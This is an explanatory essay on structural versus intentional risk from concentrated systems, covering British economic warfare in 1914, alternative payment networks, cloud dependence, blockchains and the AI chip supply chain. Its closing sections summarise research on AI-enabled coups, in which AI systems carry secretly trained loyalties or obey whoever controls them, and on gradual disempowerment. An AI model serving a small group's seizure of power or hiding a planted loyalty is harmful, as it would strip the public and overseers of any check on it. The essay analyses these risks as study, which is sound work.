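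*Roundtable XV 18* (Epstein, Brobst and colleagues, 2014), a set of reviews of Lambert's book, describes how he thinks the plan developed. In 1902, Captain George Ballard of naval intelligence suggested that trade losses might make German business interests push for peace. The Admiralty worked out the plan's broad outlines between 1905 and 1908. A financial panic in 1907 convinced many observers that one shock could spread rapidly through the world economy. The planners believed that Britain could shut Germany out of the system while continuing to use it, and that Germany couldn't do the same to Britain.

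In December 1912 the Committee of Imperial Defence, where ministers and officers discussed strategy, endorsed economic warfare. Nine senior ministers attended, including the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, who drafted the resolution. The government later authorised the Admiralty to begin some of the measures as soon as war broke out, without further approval.

The measures began in August 1914, but political support collapsed within weeks. British bankers and shippers stood to profit from trade with Germany and lobbied for exemptions. The Foreign Office passed on protests from neutral countries, especially the United States. American cotton growers had borrowed money against their crop and couldn't ship it to Europe, which raised the prospect of mass defaults in the South. The South was President Wilson's political base, and congressional elections were three months away. By the end of August,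 Britain had relaxed and then virtually abandoned the measures. Later that year it returned to a more traditional blockade.

### Did Britain really have such a plan?

The reviewers in the roundtable all admired Lambert's book, but other historians doubt that quick victory through economic collapse was ever central policy. Seligmann (2017), in *Failing to Prepare for the Great War?*, accepts that economic warfare was an important part of the navy's plans, but argues that its purpose was to provoke the German fleet into leaving harbour so that the British could fight it.

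Several documents support him. Rear-Admiral Ernest Troubridge, who was responsible for naval war planning, told a government enquiry that more suffering in Germany would increase public pressure on the German fleet to come out. In the navy's war plan of December 1912, the month of the committee's endorsement, planners also expected that stopping German shipping would tempt Germany to fight. Even Charles Ottley, who had great faith in economic pressure as director of naval intelligence, thought it might work "slowly perhaps".

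Seligmann also points out that in May 1912 the navy gave up its plan to blockade the German coast, because submarines, mines and coastal guns had made it too dangerous. The navy fell back on seizing war goods bound for Germany, which it considered a much weaker method. He argues that this should have alarmed the admirals if they had expected to win by ruining the German economy, but it didn't. Their lack of alarm is good evidence against a plan to win by blockade. It is weaker evidence against Lambert's view that using British banks and ships was partly a way to avoid the difficulties of a blockade.

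Strachan thinks Lambert selectively presented one strand of British thinking as a coherent plan. In Strachan's view, the nearest thing to a naval war plan was the War Book, which Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, first produced in 1912. It listed the legal and financial steps each department should take to stop German trade. The government put it into effect in August 1914, but Hankey expected a long war.

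This weakens one of the main reasons for believing Lambert, because the measures of August 1914 could have come from Hankey's book whether or not ministers expected a quick victory. The authority the government gave the Admiralty in advance is stronger evidence that the government took economic warfare seriously, but it doesn't show what ministers thought economic warfare would achieve. Britain probably did plan to use its commercial position against Germany, but Lambert probably overstates how far the government had agreed to do so to win quickly.

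### What each account explains

An intent-based account of this history explains why Britain targeted Germany, who approved the measures and who abandoned them. It also identifies the people responsible, such as Asquith. But it doesn't explain why Britain had this option and Germany didn't.

A structural account starts with the ships, banks and cables, which would have been just as useful against a different enemy. At the turn of the century the Admiralty had been thinking mainly about war with France. Removing one enthusiastic officer would also have made little difference, because the panic of 1907 led people in several countries to think of finance as an instrument of power, as Epstein and colleagues show. If Seligmann and Strachan are right about the plan, the intent-based account has to change substantially, but the structural one changes much less because London's banks were equally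 important to world trade either way.

Structure also helps to explain why Britain relented. The writer Norman Angell had argued before the war that modern economies depended on one another so heavily that war would be irrational. Naval planners thought they could use the same dependence as a weapon. Farrell and Newman summarise a similar argument by Joseph Nye about cyberattacks, that states whose systems are entangled may hold back because an attack would also hurt the attacker. Britain's experience partly supports Nye's argument. Britain attacked despite its connections to other economies, but the attack hurt Britain and its friends so much that the government soon relaxed it.

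That protection was uneven. Britain listened to American cotton growers because it needed to keep the United States friendly. A small neutral country that had nothing Britain needed could have suffered as much and had less influence.

### Objections to structural arguments

Almost any useful institution or profession could do terrible harm. A water company could poison a city, and a surgeon could kill a patient. The ability to do harm can't be enough to condemn them, because people would then have to live without water companies and surgeons.

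The objection is correct about capacity alone. Anyone making a structural argument should compare the institution with a realistic alternative and consider what would be lost by changing. Ten water companies wouldn't make anyone safer if each could poison its own district, and they might test the water less carefully. It also matters whether other people can detect and stop an abuse. Pettit's definition of domination includes this condition, since it covers only arbitrary power. A surgeon works beside nurses who can object and under courts that can punish him, so his power is much less arbitrary than that of an official who works in secret.

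A structural argument also has to show how the harm would come about. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual paper with no new data, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that AI could cause a catastrophe without any person or machine being hostile. But they insist that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe doesn't support the whole sequence. For instance, someone who predicts a disaster because many hospitals use one AI model also has to explain how an error would spread and why the staff wouldn't stop it.

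Another worry is that talk of structure excuses the people who make the decisions. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post about existential risks from AI, Rohin Shah observed that "structural" seems to imply that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. "Accident" doesn't always imply this, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

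Explaining why a decision was likely doesn't justify it. The Uber engineers worked under pressure, but they chose to turn off the brake. The managers who created the pressure share the blame, and an explanation limited to the engineers' choices might have overlooked them. Looking at structure can therefore show that more people are responsible. It becomes an excuse only when nobody asks who built the arrangement, who benefits from it and who could have changed it.

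The opposite danger is to assume that anyone who could gain from a powerful position must be plotting to use it. Historians' arguments about Britain's naval diplomacy show how this can happen. At conferences in 1907 and 1908–9, Britain tried to limit the right to seize war goods from neutral ships, the method it relied on in 1914. This looked so irrational that some historians concluded the Admiralty had never meant to obey the rules it was negotiating. Seligmann's simpler explanation is that the navy still planned to blockade the German coast at the time of the conferences, so it wanted wide blockade rights and expected to make little use of seizures.

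Even a written plan is weak evidence of what a government intends. Strachan notes that historians long treated war plans as proof that states wanted war, although the officers who wrote them were mostly thinking about how their own forces would fight. Suspicion is sometimes justified, as the three decades of SHAMROCK show. But a claim that someone intends harm needs evidence such as orders, payments or testimony, while a claim about structure needs evidence about routes, contracts and legal powers. The structural claim can be true even if everyone involved is honest, so critics who keep the two separate can warn about a hub without accusing its owner.

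### Telling the two kinds of risk apart

These questions help to separate structural risk from intent in a new case:

- If an ordinary, well-meaning person took over tomorrow, would the danger remain? If so, at least part of it is structural.
- If the same people had the same aims but no hub, how much harm could they still do? If the answer is almost as much, breaking up the hub won't help much.
- What evidence of anyone's aims exists, apart from the fact that they would benefit? If there is none, nobody should claim to know their intent.
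- Who could gain control while people still depend on the system, and could users leave before the new controller did serious harm?
- What would it cost the controller to use the power, and who could make them stop?

A country's tax office might rent all its computing from one foreign company that has always behaved well. The foreign government could still give the company orders, and one fault could still stop tax collection. These risks are structural, so a new chief executive wouldn't change them. Without evidence that the foreign government wants to interfere, the tax office has no grounds to accuse it of planning to. The office may still have good reason to pay for a backup, depending on how long switching providers would take and how much an interruption would cost.

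Suppose a tax office clerk sells a celebrity's tax return to a newspaper. His intent is clear, and dismissing him removes the immediate danger. But if he could open everyone's returns when his work required only a few, his replacement will be able to do the same until the office restricts access.

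## Leaving a hub, and whether distributed systems escape control

A tax office that pays for a backup is preparing in case it has to leave its cloud provider. Countries have made similar preparations, often after someone used a hub against them or against a country in a similar position. The substitutes have taken years to build, and one country that stopped relying on one hub now depends heavily on another.

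### Why a substitute starts slowly

Suppose a bank would lose 1,000 if a payment hub cut it off, and the chance of this is 5% a year. A substitute that reached all of the bank's partners would be worth 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 a year as insurance, and one that reached only a tenth of them would be worth about 5. If the second connection costs 20 a year, it is worth the cost only once the substitute reaches at least 40% of the bank's partners, so if every bank waits for the others to join first, none will.

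More generally, if the connection costs $c$ a year, the chance of a cut is $p$ and the loss is $L$, a bank should join once the substitute reaches a share of its partners equal to

$$s^* = \frac{c}{pL}$$

Using a hub as a weapon makes other users think they could be next, which raises $p$. If the bank now puts its risk at 20% a year, the share it needs falls from 40% to 10%. A government can help a substitute reach that share by ordering its own banks to join, but it can't order the foreign banks its exporters need to reach. The hub's controller can also raise $c$ by punishing anyone who joins the substitute.

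### Russia's and China's payment systems

Russia's central bank created a messaging system called SPFS in response to the sanctions of 2014. Membership became compulsory for financial organisations in Russia, and by January 2024 the system had 557 members from 20 countries, according to Re: Russia, a website that analyses Russian politics and economics. It has hardly grown since, with 584 members in 2024, 579 at the end of 2025 and 573 in mid-2026, according to Interfax's *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (2026). The central bank attributes an 11% fall in message traffic in 2025 to several large banks temporarily using another of its systems.

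Western governments had made joining SPFS riskier. In June 2024 the EU banned its banks outside Russia from using the system, and that November the US Treasury warned foreign banks that it might treat joining as a "red flag". Interfax's *РФ призвала Африку переходить к альтернативным механизмам передачи фининформации* (2026) reports that in October 2026 President Putin was still urging African countries to use the system.

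China's system, CIPS, is more successful. It carries the instructions for yuan payments and also settles them. It opened in 2015 with 19 direct participants, which hold accounts in the system, and 176 indirect ones, which use it through a direct participant (China Daily). By the end of August 2026 it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, according to Economic Daily's *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026).

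The value of payments through CIPS rose by 43% in 2024 to 175 trillion yuan, or $24.7 trillion, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). Growth has since slowed. In the first seven months of 2026 the system handled 5.232 million payments worth 120.3 trillion yuan (HK01's *人民幣跨境支付系統再擴張 覆蓋全球192個國家及地區* (2026)). At that rate the 2026 total would be about 206 trillion yuan, only 18% more than in 2024.

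Average daily payments through CIPS reached a record 920.5 billion yuan in March 2026, after American attacks on Iran. By May the average had fallen to 674 billion, still 5% more than a year before, according to the data company FXC Intelligence (2026). Even in March, CIPS handled only about 36,000 payments a day, and it still relies on SWIFT to carry the messages for a large proportion of them. The yuan accounted for less than 3% of payments in SWIFT's figures for June 2026, compared with 51% for the dollar. Those figures leave out payments that bypass SWIFT, so they somewhat understate the yuan's share.

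A yuan payment between two banks on CIPS doesn't have to go through an American correspondent bank. These correspondents are central to how the United States enforces its financial sanctions, according to Business Standard's *How China's CIPS could gain from Iran war and challenge dollar grip*. But a Chinese bank that also does business in dollars has a lot to lose if Washington objects to its customers. China's large state banks generally refuse to work with Russia, according to Re: Russia, while smaller ones demand high fees or complicated collateral. Russian banks can use CIPS only through Chinese participants.

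Russian companies have therefore found ways to trade without sending money across the border. In one, known as netting, an exporter's earnings stay abroad and are used to buy goods for a Russian importer, who then pays the exporter in roubles at home. Netting, cryptocurrencies, intermediaries in places such as Dubai and payments in yuan together support more than $700 billion of foreign trade.

The head of Russia's financial monitoring agency told Putin that netting takes only a few days and costs about as much as a SWIFT transfer. He had an obvious reason to say so, and Re: Russia considers the new arrangements as a whole more expensive and less reliable than the old ones. But the trade continues, so the extra cost isn't prohibitive.

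Re: Russia concludes that Russia now depends on China far more than it once did on the Western financial system. The two are hard to compare on one scale, but China is Russia's largest customer, its largest supplier of machinery and its main route for payments. Western governments had to agree among themselves before they could disconnect Russian banks from SWIFT, whereas the Chinese government could disrupt much of Russia's trade on its own by enforcing stricter rules on Chinese banks.

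### INSTEX

After the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, France, Germany and Britain set up a company called INSTEX to keep some European trade with Iran going. It too was meant to use netting. If one European company bought €10 million of Iranian pistachios and another sold €30 million of medicine to Iran, the first could pay the second €10 million, and an Iranian counterpart to INSTEX could arrange for the medicine buyer to pay the pistachio seller. But netting can clear only the smaller of the two amounts, so the remaining €20 million for the medicine would have to be paid another way.

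INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of about €500,000 of blood treatment medication in March 2020. Its shareholders, by then ten European governments, voted to dissolve it in March 2023. In a joint statement published by the UK government, *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), Britain, France and Germany blamed Iran, which they said had blocked every later proposal for political reasons.

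Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* puts most of the blame on the Europeans instead. The founding governments gave the work to officials who were often very junior and knew little about trade with Iran, and colleagues in finance ministries and central banks were reluctant to help weaken American sanctions. After European purchases of Iranian oil ended in May 2019, Europe sold Iran much more than it bought, and the governments never found a way to cover the shortfall in euros. The article's author had co-written the first public proposal for such a company, so he may be inclined to blame the execution rather than the idea.

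Iran's refusal explains why there was no second transaction, but the lack of euros would have kept INSTEX small even if Iran had cooperated fully. Russia's netting works on a much larger scale because Russia exports a lot to the countries it buys from. INSTEX could protect a payment from American sanctions, but it did not protect the European company making the payment, which could still lose its American customers.

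### European and British clouds

A parliamentary committee estimates that the British government spends about £1 billion a year on cloud services (*Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians*, The Straits Times, 2026). AWS and Microsoft may account for as much as 80% of this, though the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, says officials don't know exactly how dependent they are.

Computer Weekly's *Breaking the stranglehold* gives much higher figures, with £3.9 billion for the five largest public spenders alone. The two estimates presumably differ in what they include, such as services bought through resellers. Computer Weekly's data cover more than 1,100 public bodies, and 95% of them bought services from the large American clouds in 2023/24.

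The US Cloud Act, which Onwurah calls a legal "kill switch", is a disclosure law that lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever the data are stored. An order to withdraw a service would more likely rest on sanctions or export controls, as did the order that took Fable 5 away from its users. The tax authority, the defence ministry and the health service told Bloomberg that their data were in British data centres. That doesn't protect them from either kind of order, because both are addressed to the provider. Microsoft France's legal director accepted in 2025 that the company couldn't resist an American demand for French citizens' data.

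British departments are still expanding their use of these clouds. In the past year the tax authority gave AWS a ten-year contract worth £473 million, and the defence ministry signed a £400 million deal with Google. In January 2026, 45 members of parliament supported a motion for a national strategy on digital sovereignty, but the ministry responsible could not give Computer Weekly a date for one.

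In April 2026, France replaced Microsoft with Scaleway, a French provider, as the host of its national health data hub. A minister had promised in 2020 to move the hub off Microsoft's cloud within two years. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has moved from Microsoft to open-source software, and the International Criminal Court decided to do the same after its prosecutor lost access to his email. Larger projects have done worse, such as Gaia-X, a European plan for shared data infrastructure that has largely stalled.

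OVHcloud, one of Europe's main providers, had revenue of about €1 billion in 2025, while AWS had $128 billion. The gap is a problem even if Europe only wants to protect its public services rather than replace all of AWS. The committee estimates that the British government's cloud bill is about as large as OVHcloud's entire revenue, so a provider of that size would have to double its business to take on this one customer. A government that wants to leave may have to move its most sensitive services first and leave the others where they are for years.

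### Does using a hub wear it out?

The historian Harold James thinks a dominant state loses its power over networks by using it too often: "The nemesis of hegemony used to be overextension; now it is overuse." His argument appears in a 2021 book on weaponized interdependence, which *The New Network Literature* (Stuster, 2021) reviews. Two other contributors doubt the power is as great as it looks. Bruce Jentleson objects that Farrell and Newman measure what states can do with a hub and pay too little attention to whether those states get what they want. Amrita Narlikar describes how targets can resist.

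Stuster isn't convinced that overuse would cause the decline James predicts. He thinks China would probably have built its own networks as it grew richer, whatever the United States did with SWIFT, and that the possibility of being cut off may be enough to make a rival prepare for it. In his view, the evidence doesn't yet separate the effects of abusing a hub from those of a general shift in power between countries. He also notes that by 2021 the rival systems had achieved little and the United States remained at the centre.

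That is still largely true of payments in 2026. Russia's trade survived its banks' exclusion, which supports Jentleson, but at a cost and by relying on China. CIPS can carry some payments that the United States would like to stop, but Chinese banks still take American threats seriously. After a partial exit like this, the hub keeps most of its power over those who stay and much of its power over those who have left but still want dollars.

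But cutting a target off reduces the hub's power over it. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, which is not a neutral source, says that Russian users sent 18 million SWIFT messages in 2024, down from 70 million in 2022. A state that reads SWIFT's traffic can no longer see most of those payments, and it can't threaten to disconnect the same banks again. Stuster also warns that countries with separate networks have less to lose from a war with each other.

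### Tornado Cash

Blockchains are supposed to make exit unnecessary, because they have no hub to leave. Tornado Cash, a set of programs on Ethereum, tested this claim. It mixes many people's deposits so that outsiders can't easily tell which withdrawal belongs to which depositor. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, saying North Korean hackers had used it to launder more than $455 million. The core programs had no owner who could switch them off.

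Ethereum adds a block of transactions to its ledger every 12 seconds. Computers called validators take turns proposing the block, but most of them buy it ready-made from specialised builders, who deliver it through intermediaries called relays. There are hundreds of thousands of validators but only a handful of important builders and relays. It was unclear whether American sanctions on Tornado Cash applied to builders and relays, but several, including the largest relay at the time, left out its transactions to be safe.

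By the best-known count, from the website MEV Watch, the share of blocks that came through these filtering relays peaked at about 79% in November 2022. It fell to around 30% by the middle of 2023 as validators switched to other relays, though some large builders continued to filter. If a share $s$ of blocks excludes a transaction, and the rest accept it, the average wait is about

$$\frac{12}{1-s} \text{ seconds}$$

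At the peak, the wait comes to 57 seconds. Even if 99% of blocks had excluded the transaction, it would have got through in about 20 minutes. A hub can stop a payment by refusing it, but here every intermediary would have had to refuse. This protection would have failed only if validators controlling most of the network had also rejected any block containing a forbidden transaction.

The sanctions did more harm outside the blockchain. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, removed the project's files. Two companies that connect many digital wallets to Ethereum blocked requests to Tornado Cash, and the issuer of a popular digital dollar froze the coins held there. Most people used the blockchain through services like these, so Tornado Cash lost users even though its programs kept running. Dutch police also arrested one of the developers within days.

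In November 2024 an American appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because programs that nobody can own or change aren't property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

### Bitcoin's mining pools

On Bitcoin, transactions are mostly chosen by mining pools, in which miners combine their machines and share the income. The pool's operator usually decides what goes into a block. In 2025 the largest pool, Foundry USA, produced roughly 30% of all blocks and AntPool a little under 20%, so two companies accounted for about half. Control may be more concentrated than these shares show, because researchers have found signs that several smaller pools copy their lists of transactions from AntPool.

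Anyone who controls more than half of the mining power can exclude transactions indefinitely and reverse recent payments. But pool operators don't own most of the machines, and a miner can move to another pool within minutes. When a pool called GHash.io briefly passed 50% in June 2014, many miners left, and the pool promised to stay below 40%. Miners' ability to switch easily limits an operator's power more than the number of pools does, but only if miners notice the problem and care about it, and if there is another pool that the same company or government doesn't control.

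### Egypt, January 2011

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, with no central switch. Each network uses a protocol called BGP to announce to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. If one route disappears, the networks usually switch to another.

Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's main internet providers withdrew about 3,500 of these routes within roughly half an hour, making around 90% of the country's networks unreachable. The protocol worked as designed, by passing on notice that the addresses were no longer available.

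The government could do this because a few licensed companies connected almost everyone in Egypt to the outside world. Vodafone, one of the largest, said that Egyptian law required it to obey. Noor, a smaller provider that served the stock exchange, stayed online until 31 January. Some Egyptians got round the shutdown by using old modems to dial foreign internet providers, but that was slow and expensive. The Egyptian providers restored service on 2 February.

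Every practical route out of Egypt ran through these companies, even though they were not global hubs. A similar shutdown would have been much harder in a country with hundreds of independent connections to its neighbours.

### What distribution removes, and what it costs

A distributed system has no single office to which a government can send an order. The Treasury could sanction Tornado Cash, but there was nobody it could order to switch the service off. Many distributed systems also lack the single collection of records that SHAMROCK and the Treasury's SWIFT programme relied on. Public blockchains are an exception because they give everyone a full copy of the records. An investigator can follow a payment on Ethereum without a subpoena, which is one reason honest people used Tornado Cash.

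Repairs are slower when nobody can order them. In 1990, AT&T's engineers restored their whole network within hours. The internet's engineers published a new version of its addressing system, IPv6, in 1998 because the old one was running out of addresses. It still reached only about half of Google's users in 2025, as each network had to decide for itself when to pay for the change.

Mistakes and thefts are also harder to reverse. In June 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and took ether worth more than $50 million. The program's rules kept the money locked up for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's developers time to propose a change to the ledger that would return it. A bank could have cancelled the transfer in an afternoon, but the developers had to persuade independent miners and users to install new software. Most did so on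 20 July, but some objected to rewriting the ledger and continued the old version, which survives as a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

Some of this harm falls on other people. North Korea's hackers benefited from Tornado Cash's lack of a central operator just as its other users did, and the victims of their thefts had nobody they could ask to freeze the stolen funds. People who value distributed systems as protection against bad governments have to accept that these systems also make good governments weaker.

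### Open-weight models and scattered training

Open-weight AI models have similar advantages and drawbacks. Once people have copies, a government can't withdraw them and the developer can't change their terms or insert a new slant, but the developer can't repair them either. By contrast, when officials objected to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter and every user got it. By August 2024, investigators had found people using Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image model, to make sexual images of children. That month, the company Runway took down its copy without giving a reason, but other people's copies remained available.

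Running a large model also takes hardware that most people don't have. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes of memory for the parameters alone. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to 35 gigabytes, with some loss of quality, but that is still more memory than an ordinary laptop has. Users who rent the hardware can still move the same model to another cloud company, so they can switch providers more easily than customers who depend on a proprietary model.

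They still depend on someone to train the next model. Computers in different places can share this work, but training normally requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, because the corrections to each layer of a model depend on all the later layers. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, tested a way to avoid this by dividing a model into blocks and giving each block its own version of the task, so that a computer could train one block without holding the others.

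Toth and Oprisa's best model had an error score of 1.359 on text from Wikipedia, where lower is better, against about 1.32 for a model trained in the usual way. The model was tiny, with roughly 40 million parameters judging by its memory use, and they trained it on a single chip. A run over the public internet did worse, scoring 1.811. In simulations, the method worked as well as perfectly synchronised training when 86% of the updates arrived in time, and much worse when fewer than about 60% did. Toth and Oprisa work for the company developing the system, and they describe their claim as limited.

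Others have trained much larger models over the internet. The largest openly documented example may be Covenant-72B, from March 2026, which has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations in training at six times the parameters times the tokens:

$$6 \times (7.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23}$$

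The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, roughly a thousand times as many. The largest training runs of 2026 probably used even more. Volunteers can therefore produce a useful model without anyone's permission, but not yet one that replaces the best commercial models for someone who has lost access to them.

One party can still control a system whose machines are spread across many places. In Toth and Oprisa's shared training run, a coordinator collected the updates, averaged them and assembled the model, so whoever ran the coordinator could have excluded a participant. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres, all of which it controlled.

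## Who could use concentrated AI computing, and how far the history applies

Google can spread the training of one model over several data centres because it owns so many of them. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Google held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google designs many of its own chips but relies on another company to manufacture them, and that company has to buy its most important machines from a single supplier. Companies at several layers of the supply chain therefore hold power over AI computing, and what each can do to everyone else depends largely on its layer.

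### The supply chain in 2026

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines. Its customer TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the advanced AI chips that American companies design. TSMC earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025.

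Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could in theory do the same number of operations per second. Google has around 5 million, almost 4 million of them in chips it designed itself. Nvidia designs most of the world's other AI chips and probably accounts for around 60% of the total.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers in December 2025: 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. These add up to 6.1 million, or roughly 30% to 40%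 of the world's total.

| Layer | Largest suppliers | Share | Main jurisdiction | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | All extreme ultraviolet machines | Netherlands | Deny new machines and repairs |
| Fabrication | TSMC | About 70% of contract chipmaking revenue | Taiwan | Deny new chips, choose among customers |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google | Roughly 60% and 20% of AI computing power | United States | Deny new chips, set prices and software terms |
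| Data centres and clouds | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle | 71% of AI computing power | United States | Cut customers off, set terms, see who uses what and often read it |
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | Use 30% to 40% of AI computing power | United States | Read prompts, cut users off, set terms, shape answers |

ASML can't read anyone's prompts or switch off a chatbot. If the Dutch government stopped it from supplying a country, that country's chip factories would keep running until a machine broke, and its existing chips would still work, so the effect on its AI would build up over years. A cloud company or model developer can cut off a customer within minutes, which is why the US government sent its June 2026 order about Fable 5 to the developer.

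A government can seize anything on its territory, but may not be able to use what it seizes. TSMC's factories need foreign parts, materials and engineers, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines there if China invaded Taiwan. Working data centres would be more useful to whoever took them over. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which comes from ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to monitor and run infrastructure. Burleson had legal control of America's telephones in 1918 but still needed the companies' staff to operate them.

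Ownership of computing power doesn't look extreme by the usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If Google has 25% and the other four large owners split 46% equally, the index is about 1,150 plus a little for smaller owners, well below the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market. But all five companies are American. For a government that can give orders to all of them, their combined 71% is effectively one share, which alone adds 71² = 5,041 to the index.

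Chinese companies own just over 5% of AI computing power, not counting smuggled chips and computing they rent abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts China's share at 15% and the United States' at about 75%. Its dataset of 500 large systems ends in early 2025, and China's share has been falling.

Most of China's new computing power comes from Huawei's chips. The company's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. This is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but Horinger gives China some computing that no American company can switch off.

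### What makes computing easy to govern

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can oversee chips and data centres more easily than data or algorithms, because computing power can be detected, withheld and measured, and its supply chain is concentrated. They want to help governments manage dangerous AI, but warn that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and centralise power.

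Large data centres can be detected partly because they need enormous cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how analysts find this equipment in satellite images and compare it with building permits. By September 2026 they had located 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*), an average of about half a percent each. Inspectors could visit every site on such a list, but attackers could also use it to choose targets. The method works less well where governments publish little. Only three of the 86 sites are in China, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources.

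Computing power is excludable because a chip can be in only one place at a time. A company can refuse to sell chips, but nobody can take back a published algorithm. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping American export controls on this basis. It estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The article advocates a policy, but its estimate illustrates how much computing power a supplier can withhold.

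Chips are also easy to count, so a government can ration them. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced quotas for most countries, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s each over three years. These quotas might have slowed a dangerous project, but they would also have let the US government decide how much AI a friendly country could build. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

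When a supply chain is concentrated, a regulator has few companies to deal with, and so does an official who wants a secret favour. For SHAMROCK, the Army needed only three telegraph companies.

None of these four properties reveals what the chips are doing. A satellite image can show a cooling system, but not whether the computers it cools are designing medicines or writing propaganda. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power unless it makes cloud companies identify their customers. Closer oversight would therefore require records like those that made SWIFT an intelligence source.

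### From influence to catastrophe

Owning a large share of the world's chips doesn't in itself harm anyone. Marciniak argues that private control threatens people's rights most when people need the service, they can't easily replace the provider, they can't see how it makes decisions, and nobody can effectively review those decisions. He also points out that universities often lack the computing power to test companies' claims about their best models. Outsiders may then suspect something is wrong but be unable to show it.

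Getting from there to a catastrophe takes many more steps, and Sienicki and Sienicki want a separate argument for each. Suppose an argument has five steps. If each step has an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the conclusion has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, the conclusion has about a 3% chance. People who disagree only moderately about the steps can therefore disagree by a factor of ten about the danger.

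*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause: misuse by people, misalignment (a system pursuing goals its developers didn't intend), and the way society adopts AI. There is an argument that each could lead to catastrophe.

### A small group takes power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Their argument has roughly these premises:

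1. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom may refuse.
2. AI systems may become able to do much of these people's work.
3. A few people could control those systems. A leader might order AI that is loyal to him personally, someone might secretly train a loyalty into it, or one group might have exclusive access to the most capable systems.
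4. Everyone else may find out too late, or have nothing comparable with which to respond.

If a plot needs $n$ people and each has an independent chance $q$ of refusing or exposing it, the chance that nobody does is

$$(1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 5%, a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of keeping them all, compared with 60% for a plot that needs ten. In reality, people watch what others do. When hard-liners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. An AI system that obeys whoever controls it would remove that obstacle.

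The second premise is easier to believe for some jobs than for others. AI may be able to plan, analyse and write messages for a plot long before it can replace an army, which would take huge numbers of reliable machines. The plotters might still succeed by deceiving or bribing human soldiers. But their opponents would also have help from AI, unless the plotters had a large lead in AI.

Concentrated computing makes exclusive access more likely, but not every version of this argument requires concentration. A head of government could order loyal systems for the police and army from ten competing suppliers. More suppliers would help only if some refused or told the public.

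### People gradually lose their influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how a catastrophe could happen without anyone planning it. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, institutions that keep relying on people will tend to lose out to those that don't. Institutions will then have less reason to serve people, and people will have less to bargain with. For example, a general strike threatens 70% of a country's output if workers produce 70% of it, but only 10% if machines produce the other 90%.

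People usually correct a failure in one part of society by using their influence in another. For example, voters can make a government regulate a harmful company. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this would stop working because losing influence in one part of society would weaken people's influence in the others. Companies that no longer need many workers could spend their profits on lobbying, and a government that gets its revenue from those companies would have less need to please voters.

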